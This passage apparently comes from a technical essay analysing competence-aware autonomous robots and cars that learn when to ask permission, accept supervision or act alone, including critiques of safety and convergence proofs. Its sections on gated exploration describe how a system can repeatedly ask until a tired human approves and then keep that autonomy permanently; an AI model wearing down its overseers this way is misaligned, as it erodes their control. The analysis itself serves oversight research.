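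The percentage of all states in which the robot is level-optimal can mislead, because most of a campus is open ground where the robot may act alone from the start. In a 2021 follow-up on a similar campus, Basich and colleagues found that the robot was already level-optimal in roughly 93% of states before it had learned anything. That figure does not apply exactly to the first campus, but it suggests that a few percentage points can represent much of what the robot has to learn. Suppose that one state in five has an obstacle and that the robot makes all its mistakes there. If the robot were level-optimal in 90% of all states, it would choose the wrong level in half of the obstacle states, and at 95% it would do so in a quarter of them.

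### The simulated person

In these campus simulations, a program gave the approvals, refusals and overrides in place of a human. In the two follow-ups, it gave a random response 5% of the time and otherwise followed a fixed rule. The simulations therefore don't show how fatigue, boredom or a change of opinion about the robot after a bad day might affect a human operator's responses.

In the simulation, the researchers wrote the rule for the person's responses, so they knew the true pattern exactly and could check whether the robot had chosen the best level in every state. With a human operator, they would have to estimate that pattern, and level-optimality would also be an estimate. The result of nearly 100% is good evidence that the robot can learn from a person who behaves as the model assumes. It doesn't show whether people behave that way, and Basich and colleagues left experiments with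 humans to future work.

Basich and colleagues also argue that the learning creates no extra work, because every signal comes from help the robot needs anyway to do its job. This is convincing for a door that the robot can't open, but less so for the supervised attempts around episode 25, since the robot later managed the same delivery without supervision. The requests for permission to try a new level also take up someone's time, only so that the robot can explore. They did not run a simpler planner on the campus for comparison, such as one that always asks at doors, so the experiment does not measure how much work the model saved.

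It can be hard to tell from the outside how much human help robots already on the streets get. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes delivery robots that appeared to navigate the streets unassisted while human field operators quietly followed them along their entire routes. In the competence-aware model, this would be closer to supervised than unsupervised operation. Shop staff also loaded the food, entered preparation times, confirmed deliveries and divided large orders among several robots. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up. The campus simulation leaves out this kind of work because it deals only with getting past doors and crosswalks.

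## A car choosing its route: when human help is worth its cost

In a 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that plans routes through Amherst, Massachusetts. They listed the costs of human help and tested a simpler planner for comparison, neither of which they did for the campus robot. From the listed costs, we can calculate how often a driver has to object before the car should let the driver drive.

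### The map and the costs

Basich and colleagues represent the town as a graph of intersections joined by roads. At an intersection, the state records the car's location and heading, whether pedestrians are present, whether something blocks the view, and the number of other vehicles, from zero to four. On a road, it records the intersections at either end, the direction of travel, the number of lanes, and whether an obstruction blocks the car's lane. The planner starts with the length and speed of each road and the probability of meeting pedestrians or other complications at each place.

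At an intersection, the car can go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn, at a cost of 10 each, or wait at a cost of 1. The four maneuvers always succeed. On a road, it can continue or overtake an obstruction, at a cost of 1 each. Continuing is more likely to take the car to the end of the road if the road is short and fast. Otherwise, the car stays on the same road, where an obstruction may have appeared. Long roads cost more because they take more steps. Once an obstruction blocks the lane, continuing always fails and the car has to overtake, which succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the number of lanes.

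Human involvement adds the following costs:

| Level | Cost to the human per action | Extra cost if the human objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | 10 | none |
| Verified | 2 | 3 for a refusal |
| Supervised | 1 | 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | 0 | the human never overrides |

A left turn costs 20 in total if the human makes it, 11 if the car makes it under supervision and 10 if the car makes it alone. After a refusal, the car has to choose a different action. After an override, the human completes the maneuver at an extra cost of 10, the same as for driving by hand.

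The autonomy profile κ allows all four levels on an unobstructed road from the start. At intersections and behind obstructions, it initially excludes unsupervised operation.

The driver in the simulation is a program with fixed rules. It objects to any overtaking on a single-lane road. It objects to a right turn only if the view is blocked, a pedestrian is present and there is at least one other vehicle. It objects to going straight, turning left or making a U-turn if the view is blocked and there is either a pedestrian or more than one other vehicle. It also objects to these three maneuvers when the view is clear if there is a pedestrian and more than two other vehicles.

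Basich and colleagues varied how reliably the driver followed these rules. A driver with a consistency of 0.9 follows them 90% of the time and otherwise responds at random. A supervising driver can only override or do nothing, so a random response matches the rules half the time, and this driver breaks them about 5% of the time.

### Fewer than 40 signals

Basich and colleagues compared the competence-aware system (CAS) with a planner that ignored its own competence. This baseline planned from the domain model alone and always drove under supervision, with the human overriding it as necessary. On a fixed trip between two intersections, the CAS's average cost fell well below the baseline's after fewer than 40 feedback signals. Each average covered 100 simulated trips. These results are for a driver with a consistency of 0.9, and those for the other drivers were very similar.

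The baseline is easy to beat because supervision adds 1 to the cost of each step on an open road, which would otherwise be 1, and so doubles the cost of ordinary driving. The CAS is allowed to drive alone on open roads from the first trip. If the reported averages include the human costs, as they appear to, part of its advantage comes from that permission rather than from learning. A planner that drove alone on open roads and handed over control at every busy intersection would have been a harder test.

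Basich and colleagues also counted feedback signals over 100 trips with random starts and destinations. The baseline's total grew linearly because it never learned from its corrections, while the CAS needed far fewer signals. But this count leaves out manual driving, which produces no signal. Once the car has learned to hand over at a certain intersection, the human drives there every time and the count stays the same. Average cost measures the human's burden better because it includes 10 for each of those maneuvers.

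With all four drivers, the car became level-optimal in every reachable state. It needed roughly twice as many signals with a driver of consistency 0.8 as with drivers of 0.9 or 1.0. The fourth driver started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after every trip, to imitate someone getting to know the car. The car learned about as quickly with this driver as with the two most consistent ones. Basich and colleagues conclude that a CAS can cope with a person who understands it poorly at first. However, this driver is perfectly consistent from the fifth trip onward, so someone who took 50 trips to form a settled view of the car would be a more serious test.

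### Driving around the driver's objections

The car also changed its routes. Basich and colleagues compared its first and hundredth trips for four pairs of starting points and destinations. By the hundredth trip, the car was avoiding areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads, especially downtown Amherst and the University of Massachusetts campus.

The route matters so much because avoiding a turn can save more than choosing the right level of autonomy for it. Suppose the driver always takes over at a certain left turn. The turn costs 21 if the car attempts it under supervision and 20 if the driver makes it from the start, so choosing the right level saves only 1. Taking another route can save all 10 units of the driver's effort. A detour around the turn is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 to the cost of driving. One more intersection that the car can handle alone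 adds 10. A planner that fixed the route first and chose the levels afterwards would miss most of this saving.

### Break-even points

Basich and colleagues don't calculate when each level is cheapest, but the printed costs are enough to do so. Let p be the probability that the driver objects to a maneuver, by refusing it at the verified level or overriding it at the supervised level. The cost of the driving itself is the same at every level, so it can be left out. Suppose also that the driver takes the wheel after a refusal, and that a driver who has approved a maneuver lets the car finish it. The expected costs are then:

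- manual control: 10
- supervised: 1 + 10p
- verified: 2 + (3 + 10)p = 2 + 13p

Supervised operation has a lower cost than manual control if p is below 0.9, so it is worth letting the car try even if the driver takes over eight times out of ten. Verified operation has a lower cost than manual control if p is below 8/13, or about 0.62, but its cost is always 1 + 3p higher than that of supervised operation. Asking the driver has a higher cost than having the driver watch, and a refusal doesn't save the driver any work, because the driver then makes the same maneuver as after an override.

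On the printed costs, verified operation is never the best level, whatever the car does after a refusal. The driver is assumed to take over, but the car could instead do something else, such as turn the other way. Suppose this alternative costs D more than the original maneuver. Asking first then has an expected cost of 2 + 3p + Dp, while choosing the alternative without asking costs D. Asking can cost less than both this and a supervised attempt only if 10p² − 6p + 1 is negative, but that expression is positive for every p.

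A higher price for overrides changes this. A cost of 10 implies that grabbing the wheel halfway through a turn is no worse than making the turn from the start. If a sudden takeover is more stressful or more dangerous, it should cost more. With an override cost of 20, supervised operation costs 1 + 20p, and the best level depends on p as follows:

| Probability that the driver objects | Cheapest level |
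| --- | --- |
| below 1/7 (about 0.14) | supervised |
| between 1/7 and 8/13 (about 0.62) | verified |
| above 8/13 | manual control |

If p is 0.4, for example, a supervised attempt costs 9, asking first costs 7.2 and manual control costs 10. Asking first helps because the human can refuse in advance instead of overriding the car, and a refusal costs less than an override.

This result relies on the assumption that approval rules out a later override. Under the 2022 transition rule, an override can still follow approval, so asking still isn't worthwhile at an override cost of 20. The assumption is more realistic for a driver with settled views, who would refuse the same maneuvers they would override. To represent such a driver, the planner would need to predict overrides after approval separately.

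The break-even points also assume that the planner adds up all the costs, instead of capping human effort or ranking it against other goals.

### When a middle level is best

In an appendix, Basich and colleagues acknowledge that once the car knows the driver's responses perfectly, the best level in their driving simulations is always manual control or unsupervised operation, never verified or supervised operation. The campus robot also ended up using manual control and unsupervised operation.

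Supervised operation has no cost advantage with a perfectly consistent driver, who either always objects to a maneuver in a given state or never does. If the driver always objects, a supervised attempt costs 11 and manual control costs 10. If the driver never objects, supervision costs 1, while the car can get permission to act alone at no extra cost. Supervision would have the advantage only at some objection rates between these extremes.

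For a less consistent driver, the picture changes slightly. The next table gives the expected extra cost of a supervised maneuver at an intersection.

| Driver's consistency | Cost where the rules permit the maneuver | Cost where the rules call for an objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 (p = 0) | 11 (p = 1) |
| 0.9 | 1.5 (p = 0.05) | 10.5 (p = 0.95) |
| 0.8 | 2 (p = 0.1) | 10 (p = 0.9) |
| 0.6 | 3 (p = 0.2) | 9 (p = 0.8) |

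When the driver's consistency is 0.8, supervised operation and manual control cost exactly the same where the rules call for an objection. At 0.6, supervised operation costs less, because the driver often forgets to object and the car then completes the maneuver. The statement in the appendix is therefore strictly true only for fairly consistent drivers. The tie may also help explain why the car needed twice as many signals with the 0.8 driver, since telling two nearly equal costs apart takes more data. Choosing the wrong level here does almost no harm, but it counts as a full error under level-optimality.

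Outside the simulation, supervision can be the best level for more ordinary reasons, such as a law that requires a driver to keep watching. In that case κ permanently excludes unsupervised operation, and supervised operation has the lowest cost wherever p is below 0.9.

Supervision can also be best when the car's model leaves out something that matters to the driver. Suppose a driver objects to left turns only in snow, and the model doesn't include the weather. The objections would seem random to the car, occurring on, say, 30% of left turns. A supervised turn would cost 4 on average, compared with 10 for manual control. Intermediate values of p like this one are probably common with human drivers. In override data from two safety drivers of a prototype car, Basich and colleagues found that no feature in the car's model was more than moderately correlated with the overrides.

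### Where the harm of acting alone enters

None of the costs so far discourages the car from acting alone. Unsupervised operation adds nothing to the cost of driving, and maneuvers at intersections always succeed. A left turn through a crowd of pedestrians with a blocked view costs 10, the same as a left turn at an empty intersection. If the driver takes over the crowded turn, the takeover costs 10 and achieves nothing in the simulation, because the car would have completed the turn anyway. The driver's rules presumably reflect a fear of collisions, but the model doesn't include collisions.

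A failed attempt to overtake adds little cost. On a single-lane road, the car succeeds on one attempt in five. If a failed attempt merely leaves it behind the obstruction, overtaking without help costs 5 on average, compared with 11 for manual control if the driver always succeeds. Overtaking without help would still cost less if the car succeeded only one time in ten.

One remedy is to add the harm to the domain model as an outcome with a penalty. On the single-lane road, a penalty of just 1.5 for each failed attempt would raise the cost of acting alone to 11, the same as manual control. For the overtaking maneuvers that succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.8, the penalty would have to be 9 and 39, respectively. Basich and colleagues do give a crash a very high cost in their other driving simulation.

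*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) builds a whole planner on this principle. Its model is also an SSP, but it has no levels of autonomy. Besides a state for each location on the map, it has failure states, which the robot can leave only by a recovery action. Each class of failure has its own recovery cost, which depends on its severity, and collisions belong to a severe class. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds to cross, but 5% of the time the robot fails and needs another 300 seconds to recover. The expected time is 75 seconds, so the robot will prefer a safe detour of 70 seconds, even if no rule forbids the corridor.

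The planner relies on the 5% probability, which is hard to estimate because serious failures are rare. A robot that estimated it only by counting its own accidents would need to have many of them, and would have to start again in every new building. Rabiee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to identify the parts of a camera image where the robot is likely to misjudge distance. A second model uses this output to estimate the probability of each class of failure. The robot revises its estimate for each stretch of the map as it collects images and whenever a person or a monitoring sensor intervenes. Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures than with an earlier competence-aware method that did not predict perception errors.

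The method still needs someone to decide how heavily to penalize a collision. Recovery time is a natural penalty when a robot is stuck against a wall, but it is a poor measure of the harm when a pedestrian is injured.

Predicted overrides could also represent harm. If the model gave some probability to the driver overriding an unsupervised car, the planner would have a reason to avoid acting alone, but in the Amherst simulation that probability is zero. A higher value would help only partly, because a driver who is reading a book can't override a mistake they haven't noticed. An accident that nobody prevents gives the car no override to learn from, so the feedback profile λ does not change.

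In the Amherst simulation, then, only κ limits the car's autonomy. Unsupervised operation has the lowest cost of any level wherever κ allows it, so the car acts alone as soon as it is permitted to.

Basich and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, arguing in one of their 2020 papers that a robot does not need to know the true effects of an action that it may not perform alone. In 2022 they described the robot's ability to respect a limit without knowing the reason for it as an advantage. For instance, a robot's sensors may be unable to detect black ice on a sidewalk, but a person who knows about the ice can still refuse to let the robot cross it unsupervised. A planner with failure states can't avoid a hazard that is missing from its model and that its sensors can't detect. But the safety of a planner that relies on prohibitions is limited by the judgement of the people who grant permission.

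In the simulation, a numerical test replaced that judgement. The car could add unsupervised operation for a maneuver if the likelihood of an override was below 0.15. The printed costs always favor acting alone, so only this threshold determines where the car does so. Yet Basich and colleagues had based competence on cost to avoid arbitrary thresholds.

The threshold also implies a cost for harm. Suppose acting alone adds a cost of X whenever the car makes a maneuver that the driver would have stopped. The expected added cost is then pX, compared with 1 + 10p for a supervised attempt. The two are equal at p = 0.15 if X is about 16.7. A threshold of 0.15 therefore implies that an unsupervised maneuver the driver would have stopped is less than twice as bad as having the driver make it by hand. That may be reasonable for an awkward turn on an empty street, but 16.7 seems low for a turn among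 pedestrians. If X were 110, the car should act alone only where p is below 0.01.

Adding X to the model would also make supervised operation the best level for a wide range of maneuvers. At X = 110, it has the lowest cost of any level for every p between 0.01 and 0.9, without any prohibition. The middle levels are useless in the Amherst simulation partly because the model leaves out the accidents that a supervisor is meant to prevent.

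### Competence without permission

Basich and colleagues define competence as the level with the lowest expected cost, even if the human would never allow it. This causes a problem when the harm appears only in κ. On a single-lane road, overtaking alone has an expected cost of 5, lower than at any other level, so by the printed definition the car's competence is unsupervised operation. The appendix lists it as manual control, because the driver always objects.

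The driver never lets the car overtake alone in those states, so under the printed definition the car could never be level-optimal there. Yet Basich and colleagues report that it was level-optimal in 100% of reachable states, so they must have compared only the levels that the driver would permit. Setting the probability of unsupervised overrides to zero brings back the problem that the distrustful operator caused under the 2020 transition rule.

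Another problem with taking the minimum over all levels is that the planner must calculate the cost of acting alone even where the human would forbid it, and there the transition function T may be badly wrong. For the icy sidewalk, T might assign a high probability to the robot getting across. The resulting cost would be meaningless, and harmless only because κ stops the robot from acting on it.

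A simple repair would be to take the minimum only over levels the human would ever permit. Basich and colleagues already call this set κᴴ, and they assume in proving that the system becomes level-optimal that it can reach its level of competence through levels in κᴴ. The repair would also fit their remark that competence will generally be the highest level the human allows.

The repaired definition would make competence depend even more on the person. If the driver started letting the car overtake alone on single-lane roads, the car's competence there would rise from manual control to unsupervised operation, even though its driving had not improved. The original definition would be more useful if the model included the cost of accidents. The planner could then compare the level with the lowest expected cost to the level the driver permits, and identify where the driver seems too strict or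 too lenient. If the model represents the danger only through the driver's refusal, the planner has no independent estimate to check that refusal against.

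## A car passing a blocked lane: permission to use a higher level

In their second driving simulation, Basich and colleagues studied a single maneuver. A truck has stopped in the car's lane on a road with one lane in each direction, so the car can pass only by entering the oncoming lane. The car needs permission before it can do this unsupervised.

### Stop, edge out or go

From behind the truck, the car can't see whether anything is coming. It can stop and wait for the truck to move or the traffic to clear, edge out to get a better view without risking a crash, or go around the truck.

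In the 2022 version, the state consists of the car's position (0 to 4), the position of an oncoming vehicle (0 to 3, or unknown), and whether that vehicle has given way. Edging out reveals the oncoming lane if the car can't see it yet, and otherwise moves the car forward one position with probability 0.5. Going always moves the car forward one position, and the car crashes if the oncoming vehicle is in the same place. If the car stops, the oncoming vehicle may move, leave or give way. A vehicle that has given way stays put until the car has finished.

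Each action costs 1, and a crash has a very high cost. These costs alone discourage the planner from pulling out blindly, unlike those in the Amherst simulation. The planner also starts with the probabilities that oncoming vehicles will move or give way, which a real car would have to estimate.

The driver is again a program with fixed rules:

| What the car can see | Actions the driver accepts |
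| --- | --- |
| The truck blocks the view | Stop, edge out |
| The oncoming lane is empty | Go |
| An oncoming vehicle has not given way | Stop |
| An oncoming vehicle has given way | Stop, go |

The one exception is that the driver also overrides stopping when the car is already fully in the oncoming lane. If a vehicle that hasn't given way is approaching at that point, the driver overrides all three actions, so the car can only hand over control. In all other situations, the driver accepts at least one action, and a planner designed to avoid crashes would usually choose it anyway.

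### The 2020 and 2022 versions

Basich and colleagues first published this experiment in 2020, with a task that included a vehicle behind the car. While the car was in its own lane, κ initially allowed manual control and verified operation. Once it was in the oncoming lane, κ allowed manual control and supervised operation. The car could therefore ask the driver for approval before it pulled out, but after that it had to rely on the driver to override its mistakes.

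In 2022, Basich and colleagues removed verified operation because the car makes a new decision about every second, and they considered asking the driver before each one impractical or even dangerous. The initial κ allowed manual control and supervised operation in every state.

The costs of human help are the same as in Amherst: 10 for manual control, 1 per action for watching and 10 for an override. A driver who takes control is assumed to finish the maneuver, so a single cost of 10 appears to cover all of it. If so, watching ten actions costs as much as one takeover, even if the car spends most of them waiting behind the truck.

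The car became level-optimal in all reachable states after slightly more than 100 signals. It never became level-optimal in all states, because it got no feedback in the ones it never entered. The average cost over 1,000 simulated runs fell as level-optimality rose. Basich and colleagues note that performance can be close to optimal before a car has learned the right level in every state.

All of those signals were overrides. A hundred overrides is a lot to ask of a driver next to oncoming traffic, even spread over many trips.

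### What to allow at the start

The initial κ matters more here than on the campus because a mistake can be fatal. If the designers allow only manual control, the car hands control to the driver at every blocked lane, at a cost to the driver of 10 each time, and gets no overrides to learn from. If it also cannot add levels, it can never reach the best policy.

If the designers allow every level instead, the car may act alone before it has learned how the driver responds, while it still treats every possible signal as equally likely. If its model of oncoming traffic is also wrong, no one is required to be watching when it pulls out. Tests before deployment can reduce this risk, but Basich and colleagues warn that such tests may lead developers to overestimate a system's competence.

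Basich and colleagues advise loosening the limits where a failure would do little harm, but their own initial κ requires supervision even while the car is stopped behind the truck and can't hit anything. Letting the car wait unsupervised would save the driver 1 per step. But a driver who starts reading a message during the wait may not be ready when the car edges out, and this model leaves out the time it takes to regain a driver's attention.

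### How the car asks for a higher level

A cautious initial κ is useful only if the car can extend it later. Gated exploration does this separately for each action in each state:

1. The car lists the levels that κ already allows and the levels next to them.
2. It draws one of these at random, with a preference for levels that it expects to cost less.
3. If κ already allows that level, nothing changes.
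4. Otherwise, the car asks the person for permission to add the level.
5. If the person agrees, the car adds the level to κ. If not, κ stays the same.

The preference in the second step comes from a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

P(l) = exp(−Q(s, (a, l))) / Σ exp(−Q(s, (a, l′)))

The sum is over all the levels on the list. For example, if the car estimates a total cost of 10 for manual control, 4 for supervised operation and 3 for unsupervised operation, it picks them with probabilities of about 0.1%, 27% and 73%, so it will probably ask to act unsupervised.

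The softmax is very sensitive to differences in cost. If the car estimated that unsupervised operation cost 10 more than supervised operation, it would draw unsupervised operation only about once in 22,000 attempts. Even if the estimate were wrong, the car would almost never ask for the permission it needs to test it.

In the experiments, Basich and colleagues therefore gave each level a potential between 0 and 1. The potential drops to 0 when the car draws the level, and otherwise it grows by the level's softmax probability, up to 1. The car then draws levels with probabilities proportional to exp(potential), which ranges from 1 to e, or about 2.7. With three levels on the list, each has a probability of at least 1/(1 + 2e), or about 16%. This prevents the car from neglecting a level forever, but it also gives the estimated costs much less influence on which level the car asks for.

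These requests have no cost and the planner doesn't choose when to make them, so they are not part of the planning problem. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes such exchanges in the plan. In its model, an agent proposes an action, a person evaluates it, and the result determines what the agent does. The state includes the person's level of attention, because a distracted person may ignore a proposal that an attentive one would consider, triggering a fallback. The requests in this model concern single actions, whereas gated exploration asks for standing permission. But the same approach could let a car ask about overtaking before the trip, instead of when it is already partly in the oncoming lane.

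### A safety guarantee that depends on the person

Basich and colleagues prove that gated exploration never takes the car to a level the person would forbid. Let κᴴ(s, a) be the set of levels the person would allow for action a in state s. A system is level-safe if κ(s, a) is contained in κᴴ(s, a) for every state and action.

A system that is level-safe at the start remains so under gated exploration. The system adds a level only after the person agrees, and the person agrees only to levels in κᴴ, so each addition keeps κ inside κᴴ.

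The result is correct, but it offers less protection than it seems. Basich and colleagues define κᴴ as the levels the person will allow with nonzero probability. If a tired driver would approve one in a hundred requests for unsupervised overtaking, that level belongs to κᴴ, and using it counts as level-safe. The car can keep asking, because a refusal leaves κ unchanged and doesn't rule out another request. After 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one approval is about 63%.

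A single approval from the driver adds a level to κ permanently, because gated exploration has no step that removes levels. The level stays even if the driver later regrets the decision or a sensor begins to fail. The proof avoids the problem of regret by treating κᴴ as fixed.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents that gain autonomy one skill at a time, has a different rule. After an initial observation period, an agent moves up a level only with evidence of its competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorization. If quality declines, the system moves the agent back down automatically. A similar rule for the car would need a way to detect poor driving without the driver's help. In this simulation, nobody overrides the car at the unsupervised level, so a count of overrides would never trigger a demotion.

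Another gap is that the printed rule doesn't distinguish tentative limits from legal ones, which should be permanent. If the law forbids self-driving in a school zone but the driver would allow it, the car could ask, get a yes and add the level. The car would still be level-safe, because the definition refers only to the person's wishes. Designers would have to keep the car from requesting such levels.

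The guarantee also requires the initial κ to be level-safe, so the designers have to know what a driver would allow before that driver has used the car, and they could need different factory settings for two owners of the same model.

### How the simulation gave permission

As in the Amherst simulation, a numerical test replaced the driver's judgement. Basich and colleagues let the car add unsupervised operation if the likelihood of an override was below 0.05, compared with 0.15 in Amherst. They attribute the car's slower learning here to the stricter limit.

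The limit affects how many supervised attempts the car needs. If the car initially treats every override probability as equally likely, then completes n supervised attempts without an override, its estimate of the probability of an override on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). The estimate falls below 0.15 after five such attempts, but below 0.05 only after 19. The experiments used random forests, a machine-learning method that can generalize between states, so the actual numbers would differ.

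The limit of 0.05 also leaves little room for human error. A driver with a consistency of 0.9, like one of the Amherst drivers, overrides about 5% of acceptable maneuvers at random. Even if the car drove perfectly, the true likelihood of an override would be about equal to the limit, so the car would get permission only when its estimate happened to be a little low.

By the same calculation that gave 16.7 for the Amherst limit, a limit of 0.05 implies a cost of 30 for each unsupervised maneuver that the driver would have stopped. That is still low for a maneuver that could cause a head-on collision, although the domain model here adds a separate cost for a crash.

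It isn't clear whether the test used the driver's true override probability or the car's estimate of it. If it used the estimate, the car in effect gave itself permission to use a higher level. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether people give permission sensibly, and the safety of gated exploration depends on that.

### When the car should find the right level

A level-safe car could still remain at manual control forever. Basich and colleagues therefore also state a convergence theorem, according to which a competence-aware system becomes level-optimal as the number of feedback signals goes to infinity. The system has to follow gated exploration until further signals have almost no expected value, then stop exploring and always use the cheapest level it is allowed. The theorem has three further conditions:

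- the person's responses follow a fixed probability distribution, with each signal drawn independently;
- the system keeps sampling every combination of state and action;
- a path of neighboring levels, all of which the person would allow, leads from the initial κ to the best level.

The first condition rules out a driver who becomes more trusting over time, although *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the guarantees to several operators whose condition changes. Basich and colleagues argue that a driver's responses will eventually settle if the car's abilities don't change, so early mistakes won't matter in the limit. That holds for the car's predictions, because later signals outweigh the early ones, but a mistaken yes on the first day permanently affects κ.

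The second condition has to cover levels as well as actions. A car that always hands over at blocked lanes learns nothing about how often the driver would override it, and it could get stuck in this pattern from the start. Suppose the driver finishes the maneuver after an override, just as after a handover, and the car needs four more steps to get past the truck. If the car initially guesses that the probability of an override is 0.5, each supervised step has an expected cost to the driver of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The car expects to attempt 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 steps before it finishes or the driver takes over, so the total expected cost is 11.25, compared with 10 for handing over immediately.

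With these figures, the car would choose manual control, so it would get no overrides and never correct its guess. Gated exploration wouldn't help, because it adds levels to κ without making the car use them. But the simulated car collected more than 100 overrides, so it must have avoided this problem, though Basich and colleagues don't explain how.

The third condition can fail if a driver would let the car pass the truck alone but refuses to supervise it, because watching a machine drive is tedious and they would rather drive themselves. The best level is then unsupervised operation. If κ initially allows only manual control, the next level up is supervised operation, and the driver refuses every request for it. The car can't request unsupervised operation because that level is two steps up. It therefore incurs the cost of 10 for manual control at every blocked lane, although the driver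 would have agreed to unsupervised operation, which has a lower cost, if asked.

If κ includes supervised operation at the start, as in the 2022 experiment, the car can reach unsupervised operation. But this driver would forbid supervised operation, so the car would not be level-safe at the start and the safety proof would no longer apply. Allowing the car to ask about any level would solve the problem, but the driver would then have to decide about unsupervised operation without having seen the car do the maneuver. The one-step rule normally ensures that the car has driven under supervision before anyone lets it drive alone.

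### Checking the proof

The convergence proof relies on the expected value of sample information, which is the amount the car can expect to save by getting one more signal before it chooses a level. Basich and colleagues first argue that this value falls to zero as signals accumulate, but that part of the proof, as printed, contains an error. The counterexample and correction below are not from their paper.

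To calculate the value, one compares the cost of the best choice now with the average cost of the best choice after the signal. The car collects the signal at some level m and then chooses a level l for its next attempt. In terms of costs, the value is

min over l of E[Q(l)] − Σ Pr(σ | m) · min over l of E[Q(l) | σ]

Here E is an average over the car's uncertainty about the driver, and the sum runs over the possible signals σ. The level m has to be fixed before the signal arrives. In the printed formula, however, the probability of the signal depends on l, the level that the car chooses afterwards. (The formula also takes a maximum over what the paper calls a Q-value, so it makes sense only if costs count as negative.)

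Suppose the car already knows the driver perfectly. Manual control costs 10 and never leads to an override. Supervised operation costs 4 and leads to an override with probability 0.2. Another signal should be worth nothing, because the car will choose supervised operation whatever happens. The printed formula gives a different answer:

- for an override, the smaller of 10 × 0 and 4 × 0.2 is 0;
- for no feedback, the smaller of 10 × 1 and 4 × 0.8 is 3.2.

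These add up to 3.2, which is 0.8 less than the true cost of 4. The formula therefore assigns a value of 0.8 to a signal from which the car can't learn anything. This difference comes from responding to an override by choosing manual control, the level at which that override could not have occurred.

The printed proof reaches zero only because of an algebra mistake. It combines the two parts of the formula into a sum with a factor of 1 − λ(σ) for each signal, then treats those factors as if they added up to zero, when with two possible signals they add up to 1.

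If the signal comes from one fixed level, the result is correct. As data accumulate, the car's estimates approach the driver's true pattern, and one more signal hardly changes them. The best cost after each signal then approaches the same value, min Q. Since the probabilities of the signals at level m add up to 1, the average of these costs also approaches min Q, and the difference falls to zero. This requires Q to vary continuously with the estimates and to stay finite, which the option of manual control ensures.

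Even with the corrected formula, a low value for the next signal is a poor reason to stop exploring. In the last step of the maneuver, supervised operation costs 1 + 10p, where p is the probability of an override, and manual control costs 10. Suppose the car treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected cost of supervision is then 6. One override would raise it to about 7.7, and one attempt without an override would lower it to about 4.3. Both are below 10, so the next signal would not change the car's choice and its value is zero, even though the car has almost no data on the driver. Manual control would have the lower expected cost only after nine overrides in a row.

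A better rule would consider the value of a larger batch of signals. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) derives formulas for calculating this value before anyone collects the data. The formulas apply to observations that fall into a few distinct categories, as the car's feedback signals do.

The last step of the convergence proof has a separate gap. The system stops exploring after a finite time, and Basich and colleagues show only that it has a nonzero chance of having added the best level by then. Convergence requires that chance to be 1. If the driver agrees to 20% of requests and the car makes ten requests before it stops exploring, there is about an 11% chance that the driver refuses all ten. In that case, the car permanently uses the best level it is already allowed to use.

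The car could instead keep asking, perhaps at longer and longer intervals. If each request has at least some fixed chance of success, the car will eventually get permission. But repeated requests also make a driver who nearly always refuses more likely to say yes by mistake. Continued asking would therefore improve the convergence guarantee but make the car less safe in practice, even though it would remain level-safe by definition.

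### Converging to a low level

Even a complete proof would not guarantee that the car ends up doing much by itself because, as Basich and colleagues point out, convergence to level-optimality does not show how competent the system is.

They tested this at the blocked lane with three more simulated drivers, who responded to things the car's planning model left out. The cautious driver took over in snow, or in rain at night. The conscientious driver took over if the car kept a vehicle behind it waiting. The rushed driver took over if the car waited too long or failed to go when it had priority.

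The standard car couldn't tell these situations apart, so the overrides looked inconsistent. It learned to use manual control in a large part of the state space, including situations where the driver would have let it continue. It then received no more feedback, so it couldn't discover its mistake. A modified car that could add the missing features to its model became level-optimal in all or nearly all of the states it visited, with fewer than 50 signals for each driver.

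## Weighing human effort: a weighted sum, a cap or a priority order

How often a competence-aware system involves a person depends on how its designers weigh that person's effort against the task. The simplest way is a weighted sum of the task cost C, the cost of autonomy μ and the human cost ρ. Basich and colleagues also name two alternatives, a cap on human effort and a priority order, but don't develop either.

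### What a weight means

To keep the arithmetic short, let the task cost include μ. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest value of

expected task cost + w × expected human effort

The weight w is the most task cost worth accepting to spare the operator one unit of effort. If the robot's time and the operator's time are both measured in minutes, w = 3 means the robot should take a detour of up to three minutes to save the operator one minute.

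The people affected by the choice of w will disagree about it. An employer might set w to the operator's wage divided by the hourly cost of running the robot. A customer waiting for a parcel would prefer a lower weight, and the operator a higher one. Designers who add the costs without weighting them, as in the Amherst simulation, have in effect chosen a weight of 1.

Suppose a robot has three possible plans, with invented costs:

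| Plan | Task cost | Human effort | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 12 | 32 | 56 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 38 | 54 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 41 | 43 |

Plan A has the lowest total if w is below 20/11, or about 1.82, and plan C has the lowest total if w is above that. Plan B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only if w is above 2.5 and beats C only if w is below about 1.43.

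The switch from A to C is also abrupt. At w = 1.80 the planner picks A, and at w = 1.85 it picks C, so a change of less than 3% in the weight cuts the person's effort from 12 to 1. A designer who wanted something in between could not get it by adjusting the weight. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein warned in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022) that good weights are hard to find and that bad ones can make a system behave unexpectedly.

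### A cap on average effort

A designer may find it easier to set a limit on human help than to put a value on it. In a constrained Markov decision process, the planner minimizes the expected task cost while keeping the expected human effort below a cap. A cap of 9 rules out plan A and leaves B as the best single plan, with a task cost of 30.

The robot can do better by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability 8/11 and C otherwise, the expected effort is (8 × 12 + 3 × 1)/11 = 9, which equals the cap. The expected task cost is (8 × 20 + 3 × 40)/11, or about 25.45.

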